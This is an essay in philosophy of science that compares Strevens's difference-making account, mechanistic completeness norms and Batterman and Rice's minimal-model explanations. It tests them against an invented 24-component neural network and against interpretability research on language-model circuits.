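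*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* criticises this approach for trying to justify idealizations separately, usually one at a time. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* argues that the assumptions in an idealized model often interact, so that the model misrepresents most features of its target and nobody can separate its accurate parts from the rest. Such interactions could be a serious problem in a language model, where deleting several weak components at once may change what the strong ones do. The problem doesn't arise in the 24-component network, because its components' contributions add up.

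### The kernels of the 24-component network

In the invented network, A adds 2.0 to the margin, B adds 1.0, C adds 0.5, twenty weak components add 0.01 each, and S subtracts 0.4, for a margin of 3.3. Suppose we want to explain why the margin is at least 2. The starting model has a premise for each of the 24 contributions and a rule that the margin is their sum.

When we remove a premise from the model, we have to decide what the component it described might contribute. We assume anything from zero to its actual value, so B could add up to 1.0 and S could subtract up to 0.4. The remaining premises entail the explanandum only if the margin is at least 2 in the worst case, when the omitted components that promote the right answer add nothing and S subtracts the full 0.4.

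| Components mentioned | Lowest possible margin | Guarantees at least 2? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3.0 − 0.4 = 2.6 | Yes |
| A and C | 2.5 − 0.4 = 2.1 | Yes |
| A alone | 2.0 − 0.4 = 1.6 | No |
| A and all twenty weak components | 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8 | No |
| B, C and all twenty weak components | 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3 | No |

The eliminative procedure therefore yields two kernels, {A, B} and {A, C}. A, B and C are all difference-makers. None of the weak components is, because A needs at least 0.4 from other components to offset S, and the twenty weak components together supply only 0.2.

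Neither kernel includes S, but the explanation still depends on S subtracting no more than 0.4. The assumption about unmentioned components provides this limit, so it serves the same purpose as Weatherson's clause that nothing interfered. The assumption also restricts the weak components. If each of them could subtract 0.01 as well as add it, A and C would guarantee only 1.9 and would no longer be a kernel, though A and B would still guarantee 2.4.

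The next step is to weaken the premises. A and B don't have to supply exactly 2.0 and 1.0. Since S can subtract at most 0.4, it is enough that A and B together give at least 2.4, however they divide it. A and C also need a total of 2.4, but their actual total is 2.5, which leaves much less room for variation. If each contribution can range from zero to its actual value, and every combination has equal weight, A and B reach 2.4 in 9% of combinations, while A and C do so in only 0.5%. By this measure {A, B} is 18 times as general. C is still a difference-maker, because a researcher could start from a true model that mentions only A and C, and Strevens doesn't allow the procedure to add influences that the starting model left out.

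The explanation may need only one component, because Strevens also accepts explanations that make an event highly probable without guaranteeing it. Suppose each unmentioned component's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, independently of the others. With only A specified, the margin then has about a 98% chance of being at least 2, because it falls below 2 only when B and C both contribute very little and S subtracts a lot. If 98% is high enough, the explanation can consist of A alone.

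If the explanandum is that the margin is exactly 3.3, the model has to cover all 24 components, because any component it doesn't mention could contribute less than it actually does and change the margin. But the model doesn't need a separate premise for each of the twenty weak components. It can just state that together they supply 0.2, because how they divide that total makes no difference to the explanandum. The margin is the same whether each supplies 0.01 or some supply more and others less. (The range from zero to the actual value applies only to components that the model doesn't mention.)

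### Small factors that do make a difference

Strevens doesn't always insist on exactness, however. His example, as Potochnik reports it, is an explanation of the exact orbit of Mars that leaves out the gravity of the other planets. Their pull changes the orbit slightly, so it is technically a difference-maker, but Strevens would omit it because he thinks a small loss of accuracy can be worth a gain in generality.

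The same trade can be made for the margin of 3.3. A model that includes only A, B, C and S allows any margin from 3.1 to 3.3. Strevens judges a model's accuracy by the allowed outcome furthest from the actual one, so this model is off by 0.2, or 6%. Leaving out C instead of the weak components would make it off by 0.5. If a 6% loss of accuracy is acceptable, even the premise about the sum can be dropped.

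Strevens also claims that difference-makers dropped in such a trade "literally make no contribution to our understanding" of the explanandum. Potochnik finds this hard to accept because it breaks the link between making a difference and being relevant, which was the core of the account, and implies that an astronomer who mentions the other planets makes a mistake. She would put small factors into the framework, where people can ignore them or bring them back as their interests require. If someone asks why Mars has its exact orbit given the pull of the sun, the other planets become the main part of the answer.

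Her criticism of the words "no contribution" is convincing. The weak components are the natural answer when we ask why the margin is 3.3 given what A, B, C and S supply. But Strevens can say this too, since he also uses frameworks to handle such questions. The remaining dispute is whether the weak components add anything to the answer when the framework doesn't include the strong ones.

Bhogal has the opposite worry, that requiring entailment lets in too many small factors. Suppose some peas are smooth because both parent plants carried two copies of the gene variant for smoothness. This is a good explanation, but it doesn't entail that the peas are smooth, because a mutation could have made them wrinkled. The physical facts that prevented a mutation therefore count as difference-makers, and an explanation that listed them all would be enormous.

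An explanation could include only factors that make enough of a difference, but Bhogal points out that this is harder to define than it looks. The peas would have been wrinkled without the facts that prevented a mutation, so those facts didn't have a small effect. He concludes that the account needs degrees of difference-making, which require a measure over the physically possible ways things could have gone. He regards this measure as a kind of objective chance. The 98% figure for A relies on a stipulated measure of this kind. A researcher working on a real network would have to justify the measure, for instance by basing it on the values that a component actually takes across many inputs.

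### How clear is the idea of cohesion?

The reviewers in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews complain that Strevens defines generality, cohesion and accuracy without saying how to measure them or weigh them against one another. The percentages above show that measurement is possible in a very simple case, but only because we chose which combinations to count and weighted them equally.

Cohesion has attracted the most criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that physics provides an objective basis for saying which processes are contiguous. It notes that on Strevens's account, wings of different materials and flexibility are supposed to be contiguous, and so are collisions in gases whose molecules interact by rather different forces. But if Billy's rock shatters a bottle just before Suzy's nearly identical rock arrives, the two throws apparently have to count as non-contiguous,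 or the account would give the wrong answer about which one shattered the bottle. None of these judgments is obviously wrong, but the encyclopedia calls for a principle behind them.

Weatherson notes that contiguity is different from similarity. Very dissimilar processes can be contiguous if a chain of small steps connects them, and the set of all possible processes is perfectly contiguous. The 24-component network shows how permissive contiguity is as a test of cohesion. The premise "A, together with either B or C, supplies at least 2.4" resembles the statement about eggs or vodka, which cohesion was supposed to exclude. But the actual network satisfies both halves of the premise, so small steps can lead from any network that satisfies one half, through the actual network, to any network that satisfies the other. Judged by the sizes of the contributions, the premise is therefore cohesive,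 and it is more general than either kernel.

The premise "The 23 components other than S together supply at least 2.4" is even more general and is also contiguous, but it refers to every weak component. The weak components stay out of the explanation only if the researcher removes premises before merging them, or if some further rule forbids the merger. Causal entailment does rule out "All 24 components together supply at least 2", because a fact can't be its own cause.

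Potochnik's main objection is that cohesion excludes too much. She discusses the Lotka–Volterra equations, which describe how populations of predators and prey rise and fall together:

rate of change of prey = a × prey − b × prey × predators

rate of change of predators = c × prey × predators − d × predators

Here a is the growth rate of the prey, d is the death rate of the predators, and b and c describe how encounters between prey and predators affect each population. The equations apply to lions hunting zebras and to spiders catching flies. These processes have little in common physically, so a model that covers both is not cohesive.

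Strevens replies that the equations explain population changes within a framework that assumes one species preys on the other. He still considers this inferior to an explanation that specifies how the predation works. He admits that ignoring such mechanisms is appealing, but can't see how to state a condition that allows black boxes in standalone explanations while excluding disjunctions such as "eggs or vodka". He gives a similar answer about universality in physics, where very different materials behave alike. In correspondence reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggests that the physical differences belong in the framework.

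Potochnik answers that biologists show no sign of preferring the standalone version. They use terms such as "fitness", "camouflage" and "predator" whenever these are convenient, without checking whether the underlying processes are contiguous. Strevens describes his project as an account of the explanations scientists actually give and names scientific practice as his most important evidence, so he can't easily reply that biologists ought to want more. By that standard, Potochnik has the stronger argument. She would keep frameworks but stop treating explanations that use them as second-best, which would suit circuit research well.

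Weatherson raises a similar problem with an example from economics. When the US government auctioned rights to drill for oil in the Gulf of Mexico, firms that already held a neighbouring tract made large profits on average, while other bidders made roughly none. Economists explain this with a game in which two players bid for something worth x, a number between 0 and 1. The informed player knows x, and the other player knows only that every value is equally likely. In equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy, the informed player bids x/2 and the other bids a random amount between 0 and 1/2:

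informed player's expected profit = chance of winning × profit if successful = x × (x − x/2) = x²/2

The uninformed player outbids the informed one only when x is less than twice the uninformed bid. When the uninformed player wins, the prize is therefore worth, on average, exactly what they paid, so their expected profit is zero.

Firms may play these strategies because their managers are rational, because the firms fear that their plans will leak, because they employ game theorists, or because firms that bid differently have gone out of business. These processes are not contiguous, so the account implies that a widely accepted explanation is a poor one.

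Strevens (2012) responded to his critics in *Replies to Weatherson, Hall, and Lange*, but Weatherson had already found three possible answers in the book and rejected them. First, some equilibrium explanations are cohesive, such as the explanation of why a ball released anywhere on the rim of a basin ends at the bottom, but that is because all of the ball's possible paths are alike. Second, Strevens could put the fact that firms reach equilibrium into the framework, but economists often want to explain that fact rather than assume it. Third, the explanation could refer to whatever process actually led a firm to equilibrium, without describing it. This might work for a single firm, but the explanandum is an average over firms that reached equilibrium in different ways. Weatherson concludes that the relevant cohesion is by the standards of economics, not physics.

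### Causes and their backups

Hall (2012), in *Comments on Michael Strevens's Depth*, argues that causal entailment itself can't do what Strevens needs. Imagine a small network of idealised neurons with two routes to a final neuron. The first neurons of both routes fire at the same moment. The first neuron of the main route starts a signal that makes the final neuron fire. It also blocks the other route, which would otherwise have made the final neuron fire. The final neuron obviously fires because of the main route, and the blocked route is only a backup.

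Hall then constructs a causal model that includes the firing of the backup's first neuron, the wiring, the laws governing the neurons and the absence of outside interference, but not the firing of the main route's first neuron. Its premises are true and entail that the final neuron fires, because the backup makes it fire if the main route doesn't. The premise about the backup can't be removed without losing this entailment, so the backup is a difference-maker by the eliminative procedure.

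Strevens would want to say that this entailment isn't causal, since the backup's signal never arrived. To block this reply, Hall adds that a firing neuron emits radiation that changes how other neurons fire but not whether they do. The backup now causally influences the final neuron by making it fire green instead of red, and Hall argues that the derivation therefore satisfies Strevens's official definition of causal entailment. To exclude the derivation, one would already have to know which process produced the firing, and the definition was supposed to help settle that.

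This matters for circuits because language models also contain backups. A circuit researcher can at least record the activity at every step and see that the blocked route carried no signal. But the researcher learns this by tracing the process, not by checking what follows from a set of premises, so it supports Hall's diagnosis more than it helps Strevens.

Hall's own solution begins with cohesion, since he agrees with Strevens that an explanation should group the actual process with relevantly similar ones. A window would also have broken if Suzy had set off a bomb instead of throwing a rock, or if she had thrown the rock so hard that it missed but caused a sonic boom, and neither fact helps to explain why her throw broke it. But Hall doubts that fundamental physics can set the standard of similarity. He suggests classifying processes in whichever way best organises our causal knowledge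 of a subject into informative, widely applicable generalisations. The main route would then count as a cause because, unlike the backup's influence on the colour, it resembles the many other cases in which one neuron makes another fire.

This would probably help with predators and auctions too, since ecologists and economists could use classifications suited to their own subjects. But it would be harder for Strevens to maintain that an explanation is simply a set of facts in the world, because what organises knowledge effectively depends partly on the people who use it.

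## Minimal models: showing that details do not matter

Strevens starts from a single event and removes the details it could have happened without, whereas Robert Batterman and Collin Rice start from a pattern that many different systems share and ask why the differences between those systems don't affect it. In *Minimal Model Explanations* (2014), they argue that a crude model can help explain such a pattern even if it looks nothing like the systems that show it. In their view, the model's explanatory power comes from a demonstration that the details distinguishing these systems are irrelevant to the pattern.

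### A toy fluid

Many fluids flow in much the same way at large scales, and engineers describe them all with the Navier–Stokes equations, which don't mention molecules. Batterman and Rice's main case is the lattice gas automaton, a computer model that reproduces this flow with very little of the physics of a real fluid. Povich (2016), in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, describes how it works. Particles sit on a hexagonal lattice, and each has one of six directions of motion. The computer then repeats two steps:

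1. Every particle moves one step in its direction.
2. If particles collide and their momenta add up to zero, as when two of them meet head-on, their directions turn by 60 degrees.

After thousands of steps with thousands of particles, the averaged motion closely resembles that of a real fluid. In a pipe, for example, the model gives the parabolic profile of smooth flow, in which the fluid moves fastest in the middle. Halfway from the centre to the wall, its speed is 1 − (1/2)² = 75% of the maximum.

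Real molecules don't move on a lattice or turn by exactly 60 degrees, but the model shares three features with ordinary fluids. Particles affect only their neighbours (locality), collisions preserve the number of particles and their total momentum (conservation), and the fluid behaves the same way in every direction (symmetry).

According to what Batterman and Rice call a common features account, the model explains the flow because it gets these three features right. They put Craver's and Strevens's theories in the same category. They object that such an account doesn't explain why the flow requires these features, why the other details are irrelevant, or why such different fluids have these features in common. They believe that a technique from physics called renormalization answers all three questions.

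### How renormalization sorts systems

Renormalization simplifies the description of a system again and again, to find out which details affect its large-scale behaviour. Povich illustrates it with a lattice of particles whose spins point either up or down:

1. Divide the lattice into blocks of four spins.
2. Replace each block with a single spin that points the way most of the four did. If there is a tie, choose at random.
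3. Rescale the new lattice so that its spins are as far apart as the old ones were.
4. Repeat.

Each round keeps a quarter of the spins, so 4,096 become 1,024 and then 256. Near a critical point, such as the temperature at which a magnet loses its magnetism, even distant spins are correlated, and the large-scale behaviour remains despite this loss of detail.

Possible systems can be pictured as points in a space. Each round of simplification moves a system to another point, until it reaches a fixed point, which further rounds don't change. Systems that end at the same fixed point form a universality class. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns*, a later paper on the same approach, defines such a class more loosely, as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences that may be drastic.

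A standard result about random numbers shows how a detail can disappear. The procedure is to add two independent copies of a random quantity with an average of zero, divide the sum by √2 to keep the spread the same, and repeat with the result. Excess kurtosis, one measure of a distribution's shape, is 0 for the bell curve, −2 for a coin toss scored as +1 or −1, and about −1.27 for a die throw measured from its average. Each round halves it, so after ten rounds, which combine 1,024 tosses or throws, it is about −0.002 for the coin and −0.001 for the die. Both distributions approach the bell curve, the fixed point of this procedure. Quantities with infinite variance never approach it, so they fall outside the class.

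For fluids, Batterman and Rice say that renormalization eliminates the molecular details that make no difference to the flow. As a by-product, the procedure identifies the features that members of the class still share, which are locality, conservation and symmetry. Scientists can use the lattice gas to study real fluids because both belong to this class.

Their second case is Ronald Fisher's explanation of why many species have equal numbers of males and females. If males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so parents with a tendency to produce sons have more grandchildren. The tendency spreads until males are no longer scarce. The argument applies to species with very different mating habits, provided that sons and daughters take the same resources to raise, on average. But it doesn't use renormalization, and Povich notes that Batterman and Rice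 don't say which mathematical method would take its place in biology. A similar question arises for neural networks.

### Lange's objections and Povich's alternative

In 2015 Marc Lange published three objections to Batterman and Rice's account. *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* sets out these objections and tries to answer them on Batterman and Rice's behalf.

Lange first points out that water and the lattice gas belong to the same class. If this lets the lattice gas explain the behaviour of water, it should also let water explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, but scientists never explain toy models that way. The reply is that neither system explains the other. Batterman and Rice want to explain why a range of systems behaves alike, and the explanation is the demonstration that the differences between those systems are irrelevant. This answers the objection, but it implies that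 a minimal model explains nothing without the demonstration.

His second objection is that belonging to a universality class is itself a common feature, so the account becomes the kind that Batterman and Rice reject. According to the reply, they never denied that a model and its targets share features, only that accuracy about those features makes the model explanatory. This reply is less convincing, because a critic could say that the demonstration is explanatory because it identifies the features on which the flow depends.

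Lange also denies that an explanation has to answer every question it raises. A symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if we don't know why the fluid has that symmetry. The reply is that without the demonstration, the similarity between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence. That possibility is a good reason to ask whether the omitted details matter, but a weaker reason to ask why different fluids share a symmetry.

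Povich, who worked with Craver on the revised test for constitutive relevance, goes further and argues that renormalization shows that certain details are irrelevant without showing why. For example, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cerebral cortex and yet seems to play no part in consciousness, but knowing this doesn't tell us why it plays none. Similarly, renormalization alone doesn't explain why water has the symmetry that the Navier–Stokes equations require while liquid crystals lack it. A physicist has to study the crystals themselves, whose molecules are often rod-shaped and favour a direction, to explain the difference.

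He also doubts that an explanation needs answers to Batterman and Rice's three questions. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can accept this explanation without knowing the physics that makes colour irrelevant to rolling, and there may be no good answer to why such different things are all round. If every common feature had to be explained before it could explain anything else, hardly any explanation would be complete.

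Povich probably underestimates what renormalization can do. In the coin and die example, the calculation shows that the difference disappears because each round halves it. He concedes in a footnote that the line between showing that details are irrelevant and showing why looks blurry for the lattice gas. But his example of the rolling objects is hard to answer, and it suggests that common features can explain a pattern without such a calculation. Even if he is right, showing that details are irrelevant is still valuable as evidence. Although we already know that colour doesn't affect rolling, we usually don't know in advance which components of a neural network we can ignore.

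### Why very different neurons fire alike

Two philosophers used similar cases to argue against Kaplan and Craver's view that all explanations in neuroscience are mechanistic. Ross (2015), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, begins with Alan Hodgkin's 1948 experiments, in which he injected currents of various strengths into single crab neurons. Class I neurons, as he called them, fire slowly when the current is weak and speed up smoothly as it increases. Class II neurons start firing only at a higher current, and their rate then changes little. Class III neurons don't keep firing.

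Biologists have since found class I behaviour in crustaceans, in rats and in most neurons of the mammalian cortex. These neurons differ greatly in their ion channels. There are over 100 molecularly distinct potassium channels alone, and a single neuron typically has more than a dozen types of channel. In 1986 Bard Ermentrout and Nancy Kopell provided the crucial part of an explanation for why such different neurons behave alike. As Ross presents it, the explanation has three steps:

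1. Simplify the model of each neuron. Some variables change so quickly that the value they soon reach can replace them. This leaves two variables, one for what drives the neuron to fire and one for its recovery.
2. Examine how each simplified model changes from rest to repeated firing. All class I neurons do so through the same kind of transition, a saddle-node on invariant circle bifurcation. We can picture the neuron's state as a point on a loop, where a resting position and a threshold position lie close together. As the input increases, the two positions merge and vanish. The state then keeps travelling round the loop, and each lap is one spike.
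3. Apply Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem, which proves that a continuous transformation turns every model with this transition into the same equation, called the canonical model:

θ′ = (1 − cos θ) + (1 + cos θ) × r

Here θ is the neuron's position on the loop, θ′ is the rate at which it moves, and r represents the input. The neuron rests when r is negative and fires repeatedly when r is positive. Solving the equation for positive r gives a firing rate of √r/π in the model's units of time. The rate therefore rises smoothly from zero, as Hodgkin observed, and doubles when r quadruples.

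Ross argues that the canonical model fails the 3M requirement, because θ describes the state of the whole neuron and r describes an input, so neither variable corresponds to a part of the mechanism. Following Batterman, she distinguishes the question of why a particular neuron shows class I behaviour from the question of why so many different neurons do. A mechanistic explanation can answer the first but not the second, because the mechanisms vary from one neuron to the next. Kaplan and Craver had written that a similar pattern in other systems merely shows that more phenomena need explaining. Ross replies that the pattern itself is what these neuroscientists want to explain.

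The theorem describes neurons only near the transition from rest to firing, so details that don't matter there may matter at much stronger inputs. It also assumes that the neurons share the same type of transition, and doesn't explain why their various channels all produce it.

### A computation that recurs in different brains

Chirimuuta uses a different example, divisive normalization. Matteo Carandini and David Heeger proposed in 2012 that it is a canonical neural computation, an operation that brains use in many contexts. A neuron's response is its own input divided by the combined input to a pool of neurons that includes itself:

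response of neuron j = γ × D_jⁿ ÷ (σⁿ + sum of D_kⁿ over all neurons k in the pool)

D_j is the input that drives neuron j. The constant γ sets the maximum response, σ determines how quickly the response levels off, and n determines how steeply it rises. Suppose γ = 100, σ = 10 and n = 2. If neuron j receives an input of 10 and its neighbours receive nothing, its response is 100 × 10² ÷ (10² + 10²) = 50. If one neighbour receives an input of 20, neuron j's response falls to 100 × 10² ÷ (10² + 10² + 20²), or about 17, even though its own input hasn't changed.

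The formula explained why neurons in the visual cortex that respond best to lines at a certain angle don't become less selective when the lines have high contrast. An earlier model by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel implied that they would. Under normalization, higher contrast raises the inputs of all the neurons in a pool by the same factor, so the ratios between their responses stay the same.

Brains can carry out this computation in many ways, and Chirimuuta concludes that the biological details of any one of them explain little. She thinks neuroscientists often explain such a computation by how efficiently it encodes information. In a simulation of the fruit fly's sense of smell, for instance, normalization strengthened weak responses and made the responses of different neurons less correlated. The simulation represented each neuron by a single number and included only 24 of the 50 known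 neuron types in the relevant area.

This case is weaker than Ross's by Batterman and Rice's standard, because Chirimuuta identifies a recurring computation and gives a plausible account of why it is useful, but offers no theorem showing that different biological mechanisms must lead to it.

### How mechanists can answer

Mechanists can reply that these explanations answer different questions from theirs. A researcher who wants to know how a cat's cortex performs the division still has to find the cells and synapses responsible. Craver can easily accept this, since his 2007 book allowed for non-mechanistic explanations in neuroscience. But the reply doesn't defend the stronger claim he and Kaplan made in 2011, that every explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic.

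Povich offers another defence, holding that an explanation must accurately represent whatever the phenomenon depends on, but allowing the dependence to be non-causal. On this view, fluids flow alike because of locality, conservation and symmetry, and class I neurons behave alike because of the transition they share. He regards the demonstrations that Batterman, Rice and Ross emphasise as methods for discovering what is relevant.

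This is a plausible account of both cases, but it gives up much of the mechanistic view. Povich concedes that mechanistic and difference-making accounts probably can't handle Batterman and Rice's examples. He still keeps a version of the completeness norm, on which an explanation improves as it represents more of the relevant dependencies and fewer of the irrelevant ones.

### What the norm requires of a circuit

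For a circuit researcher, this norm is in one respect the strictest so far, because it allows an explanation to leave out a weak component only after someone has shown, for a whole class of systems, that such components don't matter to the behaviour. A diagram of a few strong components isn't enough to establish a minimal model, since the researcher may have ignored the other components rather than tested them.

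In the invented network with 24 components, the four strong components A, B, C and S together contribute 3.1 to the margin. To explain why the margin is at least 2, consider all networks with the same four strong components and twenty weak components that each contribute between −0.055 and +0.055. The weak components can lower the margin by at most 20 × 0.055 = 1.1, so every network in this class has a margin of at least 2.0. This calculation shows that the sizes and signs of the weak contributions, within that range, don't affect whether the margin is at least 2, and it also shows why. It doesn't justify leaving them out of an explanation of the exact margin, which varies from 2.0 to 4.2 across the class.

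The proof works only because the contributions are additive. When components interact, as they can in a trained network, a limit on the effect of removing each one alone does little to constrain the effect of removing them all.

### Do trained networks form such classes?

The closest work so far is Sun and Toneva's *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026). They try to determine whether two networks perform a task by the same algorithm, without first working out what the algorithm is. They call a description of the algorithm an interpretation, and they call any network that fits the description an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if their implementations are equivalent.

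Their test generates variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. In each round, it checks whether the first network's internal activity is more similar to that of its own variant than to that of the second network, and then does the same for the second network. Similarity here means how well a linear transformation can convert one network's activity into the other's. If both networks use the same algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant only about half the time:

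score = 1 − |average number of "closer to its own variant" results per round − 1|

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. The score is 1 if 100 of them favour the network's own variant and 0.1 if 190 do.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on small transformers they had programmed to check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and produced 100 variants of each. The test gave high scores to pairs of transformers that used the same algorithm. Pairs that used different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm scored 0.01.

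Sun and Toneva then tested two sizes of GPT-2 and several sizes of Pythia, a family of language models built for research, on sentences like the one about the keys. Earlier studies had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia models. The scores were largely consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them, although two of the smaller Pythia models had unexpectedly high scores with a GPT-2 model. Middling scores are hard to interpret. Comparing GPT-2's ordinary prediction of the next token with its identification of parts of speech gave 0.48, which is higher than the score for two different sorting algorithms.

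The Pythia results resemble the patterns that interest Batterman and Rice. Sun and Toneva cite a finding that larger Pythia models have circuits with more components but the same algorithm. Something about the additional components apparently makes no difference to the algorithm, but we can't tell from the test what it is or why it makes no difference.

The test also can't establish that the components outside a circuit are irrelevant, because it assumes they are. For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier studies to decide which components lay outside the circuit, then altered those components and counted the results as implementations of the same interpretation. If some of the excluded components do affect the algorithm, the test will still count the altered networks as implementations of the original algorithm. The small transformers avoid this problem because their designers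 chose the algorithms and constrained the variants to keep them. For the same reason, they can't show that weak components are irrelevant in a network that learned its own algorithm.

Sun and Toneva also prove limits on how much two interpretations can differ, given how similar the networks' internal activity is. The upper limit becomes looser as the interpretations become more abstract, because a more abstract interpretation fits a wider range of networks. In the extreme case, an interpretation that specifies only the network's outputs fits every network that produces them, whatever happens inside, so fitting many networks does not by itself make an interpretation a good explanation.

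Nobody appears to have proved anything like Ermentrout and Kopell's theorem for trained language models. Such a proof would have to show that networks that differ in their weak components, including in many at once, all reduce to the same description when simplified by a procedure that preserves the behaviour. A more modest project is to train many networks on the same data from different random starting points. If the strong components recurred across networks while the weak ones varied, this would be some evidence that the details of the weak components don't matter, though it wouldn't explain why.

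## Where the norms disagree once the phenomenon is fixed

All three norms apply only to a precisely stated explanandum. Craver and Kaplan need a contrast, Strevens needs an event for his premises to entail, and Batterman and Rice need a pattern that many systems share. Perhaps they have mostly been answering different questions and would agree if they started from the same one. We can check this with the 24-component network, whose margin of 3.3 is the sum of A (2.0), B (1.0), C (0.5), the twenty weak components (0.01 each) and S (−0.4).

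### The verdicts side by side

The table compares a coarse explanandum, that the margin is at least 2, with an exact one, that it is 3.3. Here, the completeness norm counts a component as relevant if switching it on or off changes the answer in at least one version of the network. In the coarse case, the minimal-model norm excludes the weak components, based on the earlier calculation for a whole class of networks.

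| Explanandum | Norm | A | B | C | S | Weak components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | Completeness | In | In | In | In | Out |
| At least 2 | Strevens | In both kernels | In one kernel | In one kernel | Out | Out |
| At least 2 | Minimal model | In | In | In | In | Out, after the calculation |
| Exactly 3.3 | Completeness | In | In | In | In | In, one by one |
| Exactly 3.3 | Strevens | In | In | In | In | In, as a total |
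| Exactly 3.3 | Minimal model | In | In | In | In | In, as a total |

If the phenomenon is the network's exact margin of 3.3, the completeness norm requires an explanation to include every component, because switching off any combination of them changes the margin. For the weak components, the minimal-model norm requires only their total, because every network with the same four strong components and a weak total of 0.2 has the same margin.

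For these two explananda, the norms agree on whether the weak components belong in the explanation. They disagree about S, which appears in no kernel, about whether to add C to an explanation that already cites A and B, and about whether to list the weak components separately. Strevens would drop even the weak components' total if the loss of accuracy were small enough.

But a circuit researcher would probably start from the simpler fact that the network prefers "Anna" at all, meaning that its margin is above 0. Strevens's procedure then gives three kernels, {A}, {B} and {C}, because A alone guarantees a margin of 1.6, B alone 0.6 and C alone 0.1. None of the kernels includes a weak component. Yet every weak component is relevant by the completeness test used for the table, because switching it on while the other 23 components are off raises the margin from 0 to 0.01.

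Kohár and Krickel's version of the completeness norm gives the same result as Strevens's account here. The network fails to prefer "Anna" only if A, B and C are all off and either S is on or all the weak components are off. These ways of failing have only the absence of A, B and C in common, so the explanation names those three. The dispute over the weak components is therefore about whether a component becomes relevant by making a difference in a network where almost everything else is off. Researchers can create such a network by running a few components alone, but its behavior doesn't help much to explain why the intact network prefers "Anna".

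### Can an explanation contain too much?

Once A and B guarantee a margin of at least 2, C is relevant but not needed. Adding C could make the explanation better, worse or neither.

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, defends extra detail against an argument by Hilary Putnam. In Putnam's example, a board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 inch fits through the square hole but not the round one, because its face measures about 1.33 inches diagonally. Putnam says that these shapes and sizes explain the result. He says a description of every molecule in the peg and the board would not explain it, because other molecules in the same shapes would have given the same result. Sober answers that "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all."

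He compares the molecular description with the suggestion that the peg fits one hole and not the other because it is green. That suggestion is mistaken, because the colour is causally irrelevant. Yet Putnam's reasoning seems to treat the molecules and the colour alike, since changing either while keeping the shapes the same would leave the result unchanged. Nor can we show that the shapes are special by changing them while keeping the molecular arrangement the same, because that is impossible.

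In the coarse case, a weak component is somewhere between the molecules and the colour. It contributes to the 3.3 that makes the margin at least 2, but the margin would have been at least 2 without it. By Sober's standard, a researcher who mentions it explains too much but makes no mistake, so the standard permits including the component without giving a reason to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Sober the stronger view that lower-level details make an explanation objectively better, and uses his own example of smoking to object to it. Different carcinogens in smoke may cause different cases of lung cancer, so any one of them explains only some cases, while smoking explains most. This is a good objection if we want to know why smokers in general get cancer. It is much weaker if we want to know why a single patient did, because a particular carcinogen may well explain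 that case.

James Woodward once held that unneeded detail makes an explanation worse. On his interventionist theory, an explanation shows how an outcome would change if someone changed its causes. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard, 2020) discusses the theory using Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. When the pigeon pecks at a scarlet card, "because the card was scarlet" sounds like a worse explanation than "because it was red". Woodward's earlier condition of proportionality supported this judgment, since it required that a good explanation not distinguish between causes that lead to the same outcome.

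Lawrence Shapiro and Sober found a counterexample to the requirement. Suppose Y equals 6 whenever X is 3 or 22. "Y is 6 because X is 3" hardly seems worse than "Y is 6 because X is 3 or 22". Woodward then dropped the requirement, although Blanchard isn't entirely convinced that he had to. The counterexample does seem strong, and the pigeon case has another explanation. People naturally take "because the card was scarlet" to imply that the pigeon would have ignored other shades of red, which is false. A diagram that draws all 24 components as equal boxes could similarly mislead readers into thinking the network needed each of them. Adding the size of each contribution would prevent this without removing any detail.

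### How omitting details can add information

Darren Bradley, in *Should Explanations Omit the Details?*, argues that detail improves the base of an explanation, which states the particular facts, but worsens the link, a conditional that connects facts of this kind to the outcome. Bradley's main premise is that more informative beliefs are better, other things being equal. One claim is more informative than another if it entails the other but not the reverse. Adding detail to the base makes it more informative, while adding detail to the "if" part of the link makes the link less informative because it then covers fewer cases.

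For example, Bob coughs at a concert and annoys the conductor, who would have been annoyed by anyone's cough. "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed" entails "If Bob coughs, the conductor is annoyed", but not the reverse. The most informative explanation therefore combines the detailed base "Bob coughed" with the less detailed link "If someone coughs, the conductor is annoyed".

For the 24-component network, such an explanation would be:

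- Base: A supplies 2.0, B supplies 1.0, C supplies 0.5, each of the twenty weak components supplies 0.01, and S subtracts 0.4.
- Link: If A together with either B or C supplies at least 2.4, S subtracts at most 0.4, and no other component subtracts anything, then the margin is at least 2.

The link doesn't specify how much the weak components add, so it covers many more networks than a link that lists their values. On this view, Strevens's norm describes a good link, and Kaplan and Craver's describes a good base. One link also replaces the two kernels. Strevens needed cohesion to exclude statements like "Sam ate raw eggs or drank vodka", but Bradley can say that the disjunction is an uninformative base, while "anyone who does either will vomit" is an informative link.

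Bradley's premise also excludes links that are true by definition, such as "Substances with the power to cause sleep cause sleep," because they provide no information about the world. It excludes "If the components together supply at least 2, the margin is at least 2" for the same reason.

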